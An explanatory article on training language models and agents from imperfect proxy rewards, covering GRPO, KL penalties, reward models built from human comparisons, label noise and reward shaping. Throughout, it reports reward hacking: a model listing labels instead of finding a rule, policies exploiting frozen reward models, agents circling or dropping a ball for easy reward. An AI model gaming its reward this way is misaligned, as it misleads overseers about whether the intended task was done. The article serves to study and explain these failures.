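# Reinforcement learning from an imperfect reward signal on tasks that have no formal reward function

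## Background: learning from a score when no formula defines success

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by scoring what it does. The system gives an answer or takes an action, then receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Training changes the policy to increase the reward, by making highly rated actions more likely.

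Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), illustrates the reinforcement learning loop with a thermostat. The policy takes in the room temperature and turns a heater on or off. It receives a reward of +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. It starts by switching the heater at random and, over many rounds, learns to heat the room when it is cold. The policy learns this without being shown the right action, but someone still has to write the reward function, which takes only one line for a thermostat.

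For many tasks people want AI systems to do, such as writing a good short story or judging whether a planned experiment is worth running, no formula defines success. Developers still train models on these tasks, using scores they know are imperfect. A score may come from people's choices between two answers, a hand-written approximation of success, or another model's rating. How well this works depends on the score, what the model can already do, and how long developers keep using the same score.

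### From a score to a better policy

For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is usually a whole answer. The model receives one reward for the complete answer, and the next prompt comes from a data set regardless of what the model wrote. The policy starts as a pretrained model that already writes fluent text, whereas the thermostat's policy starts at random.

The policy's behaviour depends on its parameters θ, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the model. Policy-gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, change them like this:

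Δθ ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. A is a number for how good the answer was. The step makes the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and a larger |A| means a larger step.

Training should raise the average reward over the answers that the policy itself writes, which is the sum of π(y | x) × r(x, y) over all possible answers. The formula is the derivative of this sum with respect to θ. Only π depends on θ, and the derivative of π equals π times the derivative of log π, so the result is again an average over the policy's own answers, which a trainer can estimate by sampling a few of them. The derivation never differentiates the reward, so the reward can come from anything that returns a number, including a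 person typing one in. This makes the method usable where no formula defines success.

Using the raw reward as A works badly. If every score lies between 6 and 8, the update raises the probability of every sampled answer, and noise obscures the useful part of the update. Lambert explains that subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt, reduces the variance of the update without changing its expected value. The result, called the advantage, is how far an answer's reward lies above or below that average.

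Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a simple way to compute it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict the reward. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of G answers to one prompt and compares them with each other:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

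Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a prompt and two of them pass a check. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages total about 3.46, which equals the combined size of the six negative ones.

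Every token (word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so a clumsy opening in a passing answer is reinforced as strongly as the good reasoning after it. Training can distinguish the two only through repeated sampling. If only one of the eight answers passes, its advantage rises to +2.65 because success is rarer within the group. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

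Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Doing so gives extra weight to prompts on which almost all answers succeed or almost all fail, so a variant known as Dr. GRPO drops the division. Lambert points out that this also reduces the weight on hard prompts with a single success, from which the policy may have the most to learn.

*DeepSeekMath* took its scores from a trained model rather than a formula. It sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 mathematics questions. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model beat the model it started from on every benchmark tested, including some unlike the training questions.

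### Why a task may have no formal reward

A task can lack a formal reward because nobody can write down what counts as success, because checking whether an answer succeeded takes too much time or money, or because competent people disagree about what success is.

Success is hard to define for some tasks, such as writing a short story. Readers can usually say which of two stories they prefer, but they cannot turn that preference into a rule that a program could apply. A story could meet any checklist of length, dialogue and plot turns and still be dull. Lambert traces reinforcement learning from human feedback to such "hard-to-specify problems", which he says arise because people's preferences are hard to express.

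In drug design, by contrast, success is fairly clearly defined as patients doing better on the drug than without it. But clinical trials take years, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) note in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* when discussing what limits AI's effect on medicine. Trials are therefore too slow to provide the reward for a training run that scores dozens of answers to every prompt.

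When someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job for a risky one, the reply is hard to score because one sensible adviser would urge caution and another would encourage the move. Hiring more raters gives a better estimate of how opinion divides, but it does not settle which reply deserves the higher score. Somebody still has to decide whose judgment counts, or how to average the raters' judgments.

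These obstacles call for different remedies. A cheap stand-in for a clinical trial can occasionally be checked against a real trial. The story has no later measurement to check against, so the only further evidence is the opinions of more readers. Many tasks combine the obstacles. For example, nobody has a formula for a clever experimental design, running the experiment may take months, and reviewers may still disagree about whether the result was worth having.

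Even in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a final answer with a key or run code against tests, the score is only an approximation. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that answer checks usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer, and that unit tests never cover everything a program might do. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite an audit of widely used mathematics checkers. Depending on its settings, a checker accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the correct one. Tasks with a formal reward therefore differ from those without one only in how closely the score tracks success, though that difference matters a great deal.

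### True reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

The true reward, often called the ground truth reward in research papers, is the score an answer would get if someone could measure perfectly what people want. It is unavailable for most tasks, so training uses an imperfect score, the proxy reward, in its place. The proxy reward may come from a reward model, which is trained on people's judgments; a judge, which is a language model that scores answers, often against written criteria; or a verifier, which marks answers right or wrong. Training raises the average proxy reward in the hope that the average true reward will rise with it.

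Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward through answers or actions that do not serve the intended goal. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models were supposed to work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether the predicted labels were right. Models trained by reinforcement learning began listing the labels one by one without finding any rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. This behaviour requires no wish to cheat, because the training update makes whatever scored well more likely, and listing labels scored well. Training has reached over-optimization when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

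A common brake is the KL penalty. It charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as, so that training maximizes

average proxy reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero when the two models behave identically. A policy that had given up half of its former answers by probability, and kept the rest in their old proportions, would have a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. One that had narrowed to a thousandth of them would have a divergence of 6.9.

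The KL penalty limits how far a policy can follow its proxy reward, whether that makes the answers better or worse, because it carries no information about which answers are good. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.04. Lambert reports that KL penalties have since become less common, and that many systems for training on checkable reasoning problems turn them off. Turning them off is easier to justify when a program checks the answer than when a learned model scores it.

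### Why a rough score can be enough to start

The group comparison in GRPO removes much of what a score might get wrong. If a judge gives the two good answers in the earlier group of eight 7 out of 10 and the other six 6 out of 10, the mean is now 6.25, the standard deviation is still 0.433, and the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. A harsher judge that gives 2 and 1 produces the same update. So does one that gives 9 and 3, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The calculation doesn't use a story's absolute worth, so the judge only has to score better stories above worse ones for the same prompt.

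Random mistakes do less damage than one might expect, for a related reason. Suppose a verifier passes 80% of good answers and wrongly passes 30% of bad ones. Good answers then earn 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.3. Subtracting the group mean removes what these averages share, so the difference of 0.5 drives learning. This difference, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is Youden's index, J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes its effect in an idealized model with only good and bad answers. In that model, when J is positive, the share of bad answers shrinks, and noise slows learning without changing where it ends up. When J is zero, the policy drifts, and when J is negative, it gets steadily worse.

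Random errors do more harm in real training than in the model, but Gupta and Joshi find the same broad pattern in their survey. The errors mostly slow learning, although they also lower the final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a KL penalty.

Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of policy and a single prompt, that scoring an answer wrongly has a negligible effect if the policy almost never gives that answer. They also show that scoring a mediocre answer too low can help, because it keeps the policy from settling on that answer when a better but rarer one exists. Counting a proxy's mistakes is therefore a poor way to predict the effect of training on it.

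Training can withstand these errors only if they do not depend on something the policy can control. A point that a judge adds to every answer cancels out, but a point added only to long answers gives them a positive advantage, and the policy learns to write at length. Gupta and Joshi find that false passes which a policy can learn to trigger may stall training or make it collapse, sometimes even when they were rare at the start. A rough score is therefore good enough to start with if its errors are close to random among the answers the policy currently gives.

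### The practice in late 2026

Until recently, reinforcement learning was a small last step in building a language model. In the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes training across about a million environments (tasks that come with their own tools and scoring), with the big runs using more than 10,000 chips for weeks. For DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, reinforcement learning took about 5% as many chip-hours as pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. For Beam, a model of October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many chip-hours as pretraining. Much of that time goes into sampling answers, so reinforcement learning's share of the actual computation is smaller than its share of chip-hours.

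According to an industry estimate in the same lecture, the share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing that goes to reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining rises from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

This later training consists of three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores the model's answers with a proxy built from people's preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores them with a check for correctness. The results are uneven. Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

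Anyone who wants to train on an open-ended task has to begin with some signal, and the mechanics above raise three questions about it.

- Does it point the right way? Among the answers that the policy gives now, better ones must on average score higher than worse ones.

- Can the policy reach good answers at all? An update can reinforce only what the policy has sampled, and a brilliant story that never turns up among the eight earns nothing.
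- How long does the signal stay useful? Each update changes the answers that come next, and a score that was reliable on the early ones may be easy to fool later.

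## Comparisons by people as the first reward signal

When nobody can write a reward function for a task, a person can still judge how well a policy did. But some policies need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch and score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore asked people to judge less than 1% of the policy's behaviour, trained a reward model to predict those judgments, and used the model to score the rest.

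### Why people compare instead of scoring

The raters in that project chose the better of two short video clips rather than scoring them. Christiano and colleagues had found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Scores depend on each reader's private scale, so one reader's 7 for a story may be another's 5, and the same reader may score more harshly after an unusually good story. Choosing the better of two stories doesn't require a scale, and it takes less skill than giving a demonstration. A person who can't show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip can still see which of two attempts came closer.

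Comparisons provide little information. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), estimated a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. A comparison also doesn't show how much better the preferred clip was. In a game, a clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 get the same label when each is compared with a clip worth 10. The reward model can learn the difference only if other pairs happen to connect the values in between.

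Christiano and colleagues tested how much this loss matters by having a program supply the exact score of each clip. On simulated robot tasks, reward models trained on comparisons still worked much better than those trained on scores, probably because the scores varied so widely that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, where the researchers had already reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of training was consistently better.

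### From choices to rewards

To turn choices into numbers, nearly all of this work uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing, just as in GRPO's group comparison.

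A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number. For each comparison, training lowers the loss

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model currently gives story A a reward of 1 and story B a reward of 0, and therefore predicts a 73% chance of A winning. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31, and the update widens the gap between the rewards with a gradient of size 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the rater meant to pick A but clicked on B, the loss is 1.31, and the update narrows the gap with a gradient of size 0.73. The gradient from the wrong label is almost three times as large as the gradient from the right one, and this ratio grows with the gap.

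If ten people compare the same two stories and nine choose A, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share of 0.9, which takes a gap of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If one of the nine clicks on the wrong story, the split becomes eight to two and the fitted gap falls by about a third, to 1.39, but story A still leads. Most data sets, however, hold only one label per pair. If that label is wrong, no other label for the pair can correct it, and the reward model ranks the two stories properly only if it has learned from other pairs what good stories have in common.

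When wrong labels are random, their overall effect has a simple form. If p is the true probability of preferring A and each label flips with probability ε, then the probability of recording A is

ε + (1 − 2ε)p

as *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) writes it. With p = 0.9 and a flip rate of 20%, the recorded share is 0.74 and the fitted gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. The order survives any flip rate below one half. Above it, the order reverses, and the labels alone cannot reveal that this has happened: a 20% flip rate with A better produces exactly the same data as an 80% flip rate with B better.

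Some preferences do not fit the model because no assignment of scores to the options can reproduce them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The method of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes in parallel.

1. The policy acts in a game or simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
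2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour. A person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says that the two cannot be compared, in which case the system discards the pair.
3. The reward model trains on the collected comparisons, and the updated version goes back to the first process.

A person judges a whole clip, but training the policy requires a reward at every moment. The reward model therefore scores each moment, and a clip's r in the Bradley–Terry formula is the sum of these scores. Over many comparisons, the model learns to give a high reward to whatever repeatedly appears in the preferred clips.

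In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors did most of the rating. They read a sentence or two about the task, were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen", and answered in three to five seconds. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes.

The reward model was an ensemble of three models, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the reward was the average of their predictions. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent people the ones on which the predictions differed most, since disagreement presumably meant the data were thin. On some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random, and Ibarz and colleagues later went back to random picking.

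The researchers also made a longer-lasting adjustment, which was to assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%, and the predicted probability p becomes 0.05 + 0.9p. The adjustment limits the effect of careless clicks on easy pairs. If the reward gap is 6 and the rater picks the wrong clip, the ordinary loss is 6.0, and training pushes the model hard to fit the mistake. With the adjustment, the loss on a single label can't exceed 3.0.

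Researchers used comparisons to train behaviours that had no reward function. In the best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in under an hour. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg. With about 1,300, a policy for the driving game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them.

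To measure how much performance the method loses without the true reward, the researchers also tested it on tasks that do have a score, which they hid from the policy. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. When a program made the comparisons using the real score, 3,300 labels were enough to roughly match ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong, but no number of labels tested did so on Breakout or Space Invaders. Human labels worked about as well as the same number of labels from the program or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer labels from the program. On Q*bert, the policy trained on human labels failed to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, human labels worked better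 than training on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car while the score counted only completed passes. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. The most damaging change was to collect all the comparisons at the beginning and never update the reward model afterwards. The reward model then learned only from comparisons of an untrained policy's behavior, so it captured only part of the true reward, and the policy maximized that part. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same volley over and over. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

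### Starting from demonstrations

A policy that begins with random actions gives raters little to compare. In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, an untrained player almost never reaches anything worth points, so both clips usually show nothing of interest. Ibarz and colleagues therefore recorded an expert playing each game and trained the policy to imitate the recordings before starting the loop of clips, comparisons and reward-model updates.

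"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" tested agents on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons per run, which would take a person about nine hours to label. A program that knew the true score made most of the comparisons. With only about 1,000 comparisons, combining demonstrations and preferences beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. Without demonstrations, agents trained on preferences made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score, though it hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played badly. Imitation alone can hardly surpass the expert, but the policies trained on preferences reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro.

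Because a program made the labels, the researchers could also make a known share of them wrong. Their human raters mislabeled 5% to 10% of pairs. In the appendices of *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, errors at that rate made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where informative comparisons are rare.

Some human labels were consistent but taught the policy the wrong goal. In Pong and Breakout, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the policy sometimes dropped the ball on purpose because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater punished deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the policy became passive. A flip-rate model cannot represent such labels, because the rater was teaching a different goal from the one the researchers measured, and more labels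 of the same kind would have taught the rater's goal more precisely.

The researchers also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new policies on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies exploited loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. Such lasting reward hacking appeared only with frozen reward models. While people kept comparing clips, they could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common.

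### Summaries and instructions

When the method is applied to text, people compare whole answers instead of clips. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained reward models with the loss above, then trained policies with PPO and a KL penalty. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from length, as the preference for the researchers' models fell by about five percentage points when they compared summaries of equal length.

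An earlier project had produced summaries that labelers rated highly but researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and kept measuring how often the labelers' judgments agreed with the researchers' own.

OpenAI then extended the procedure from summaries to whatever its customers asked for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for later chatbots. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these answers. Labelers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, but they overlap heavily because each answer appears in eight of them.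 When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt at once. Finally, they used PPO to train the policy on the reward model's scores.

Labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Both models are obsolete as of late 2026, but the loss function is still in use, and the agreement rates from these two projects are still a useful reference.

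| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | two labelers, training data | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | two researchers | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | majority of three labelers, and a researcher | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | two labelers, news summaries | 66.9% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | reward model and labelers, news summaries | 66.5% |
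| Ouyang and colleagues | two labelers from the training group | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | reward model and labelers it had learned from | 72.4% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | reward model and labelers it had not learned from | 69.6% |

Two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so people who agree 72% of the time are not very reliable. If each person independently picks the better answer with probability q, two people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.72 when q is about 0.83. On the same assumption, a majority of three should agree with a further person 78% of the time, close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues measured. A perfect reward model would then match about 83% of single labels. The reward models in the table fall well short of that and are roughly as good as one additional labeler.

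Averages also hide where a reward model goes wrong. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edits made a summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time, so the model was biased towards longer summaries.

Three labels per pair would have been more reliable than one, but the researchers usually bought one label each for three times as many pairs. They also found that discarding labels rarely helped. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth keeping, and excluding the workers who agreed least with others brought no improvement.

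### How consistent raters are with themselves

Two people can disagree because one made a mistake or because they want different things. Asking the same person twice roughly separates these causes. For *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark of video generators, one rater made all 750 comparisons twice and gave the same answer 89.7% of the time, while different raters agreed only 66.9% of the time. Most of the disagreement seems to reflect differences in taste, although the 89.7% figure comes from a single rater.

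Judgments of chatbot answers look less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts nearly random labels for close pairs.

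Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that sometimes there is no preference to measure. They searched two data sets of numerical ratings for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harmfulness score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

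More important for training, the inconsistency was systematic rather than random. More consistent raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, and excluding the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the effect could be an artefact, since a rater who marks nearly everything close to 100 will look both strict and consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model, and the experience with summaries gives some reason to doubt it.

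Disagreement between people also often has identifiable causes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces it to differences over length, layout, taste, and whether the model should have refused. A single reward for each answer averages over these differences, so the reward model suits neither a reader who wants two sentences nor one who wants two pages.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped known shares of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, and trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the result. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of the smaller model, which has 86 million parameters, by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive, falling by half at a flip rate of 16% in that model and 33% in one with 2 billion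 parameters. This fits the arithmetic of the two stories, where random flips shrank the gap long before they changed the order. Accuracy measures only the order, so a developer who tracks only accuracy will miss much of the damage.

The harm from wrong labels depends on which pairs they affect. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps, the signal stayed largely intact, but flipping the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. People also contradict themselves most on close pairs, so experiments that flip labels uniformly at random probably understate the harm of real label errors. With half of all labels flipped, which leaves no information about preference, the reward model's scores still tended to rise with length rather than being random.

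Asking raters to justify their choices is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a fluent justification is poor evidence that the label reflects a settled preference. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot replies and then, on 200 occasions, showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and many wrote reasons for preferring the reply they had rejected. The swap came after the choice, so the result does not mean that 91% of ordinary labels are wrong.

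### Modeling the errors

Correcting for wrong labels requires knowing how many there are, and current estimates differ widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share at 3.6% in one human-labeled data set, HelpSteer, and at 39% in HH-RLHF. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model's judgments to flag 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF as suspicious. Flipping those labels raised the trained policy's win rate against its starting point from 51.0% to 55.7%, so many of them were probably wrong. On summaries, flipping the flagged labels added less than a percentage point. Such methods count a label as noise when it conflicts with a model's prediction, so they can count a minority taste as a mistake.

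Later papers replace the 2017 assumption of a constant error rate with more detailed models. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the probability that a preference label is flipped depends on the particular pair of answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability together with the most likely true label, then uses both in training. This works best when the data set records who gave each label, which not all data sets do.

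*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead gives less weight to comparisons whose labels look flipped. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In simulations with no wrong labels, its estimation error was 0.178, against 0.162 for ordinary DPO. Two methods that assume some labels must be wrong had errors of 0.311 and 0.445. Overestimating the noise therefore adds error, because the method then corrects labels that were already right.

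None of these models can fully recover a mixture of raters who want different things. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the types of rater in a data set or their proportions. Identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers. InstructGPT's labelers produced such rankings in 2022, but HH-RLHF contains only pairs.

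## Hand-written proxy rewards and how to repair them

Collecting thousands of comparisons takes time and money, so developers often start with a reward they write themselves. They choose a quantity that a program can measure and that usually goes with success, such as distance to a destination, average traffic speed or points in a game. Such a proxy takes very little computation and can score every step of training, but it is vulnerable to reward hacking.

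### How a bonus for progress rewards going in circles

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), gives a small example. A bicycle can stand at four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each move earns −1 point, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. Riding straight from the first position to the goal therefore earns 97.

A policy that starts with random moves may take a long time to find the goal, so the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points, and a move back still loses 1. Riding straight to the goal earns 106 points. But moving one position forward and one back earns 1 point, and the policy can repeat this forever. After 107 repetitions, it has earned more than the direct ride without reaching the goal.

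Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. In the passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that they rewarded the agent for approaching the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of bonus that rules this out. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher the closer the state seems to be to success. A move from s to s′ then earns the ordinary reward plus

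F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1. Training multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, so later rewards count for less.

In the bicycle example γ is 1, and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns 3 extra points, but a move back now loses 3. A move forward and a move back together therefore lose 2 points, as they did before the designer added any bonus.

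The same cancellation happens on any path. For a path through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, and the same happens for every state in between. If the designer sets the potential of all final states to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state but not on the policy. Shaping therefore shifts the expected total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

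Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without assumptions about how the environment works, no other bonus of this kind guarantees that the best policy stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates this converse.

The guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this when it takes the potential from a model that interprets images and text, and improves it throughout training. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the learner's value estimates at the potential. The potential is thus a first guess at how much reward the policy can still earn from each state, and a good guess speeds up learning because the estimates need less correction.

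However, agents can still behave badly during training even when the best policy is unchanged. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents that could see only nearby cells to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with one gap. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning, but one based on straight-line distance didn't detectably speed it up and more than doubled deaths in lava early in training.

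The deaths occurred because lava, as a final state, had a potential of 0, the same as the goal. The potential in this experiment was −1 at the start, so halfway along the path, stepping into lava raised the straight-line potential from about −0.5 to 0 and earned a bonus of about 0.5. The best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode the bonuses still cancel, but an agent that has barely started learning responds to the immediate reward.

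As a control, Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that rewarded progress but did not penalize retreat. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells was worth about 2.0 points under this bonus, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

Shaping needs a true reward to add its bonus to. In the grid task, the agent gets a reward for reaching the goal and none if it ends the episode in lava, but writing a short story has no true reward. If the true reward is zero everywhere, the total after shaping is −Φ(s₀) whatever the policy writes, so training has nothing to maximize. If the designer gives finished stories a nonzero potential, the total also includes γ^T Φ(s_T). Training then maximizes the potential of the finished story, which is another proxy reward.

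Many hand-written and automatically written rewards don't use the potential-based form even where a true reward exists. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards that language models write for tasks where success is rare, and notes that these rewards are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A bonus at every step can favor long episodes. A one-time bonus for each milestone can't accumulate in this way, but it can still change which behavior scores best. Partial credit for language models has the same problem.

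### Treating the written reward as evidence

When no true reward is available, a developer can try to infer what the designer probably meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. The reward is therefore good evidence only about what they want in those situations.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects only dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward that favors dirt over grass. The robot then meets lava, which the reward doesn't cover. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through the lava.

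Inverse reward design makes the designer's choice part of a statistical model. It assumes that

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true reward that a robot following the proxy would earn in the environment the designer had in mind. β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. At β = 0 the designer picks at random, and a large β means that the designer nearly always picks a proxy that works well there. Bayes' rule then turns the proxy into a probability for each possible true reward:

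P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) × P(true reward)

Suppose the true reward for lava might be −10, 0 or +10 points. The designer's map contains no lava, so the robot's behaviour there, and hence V, is the same in all three cases. The proxy therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot's probabilities for the three cases do not change. The proxy does provide evidence about grass, because a designer who wanted the robot on the grass is unlikely to have written a reward that keeps it off.

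To account for this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of possible rewards and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Because lava might carry a large penalty, the robot goes around it. Maximizing the average over the possible rewards would ignore the uncertainty, since that amounts to using a single average reward.

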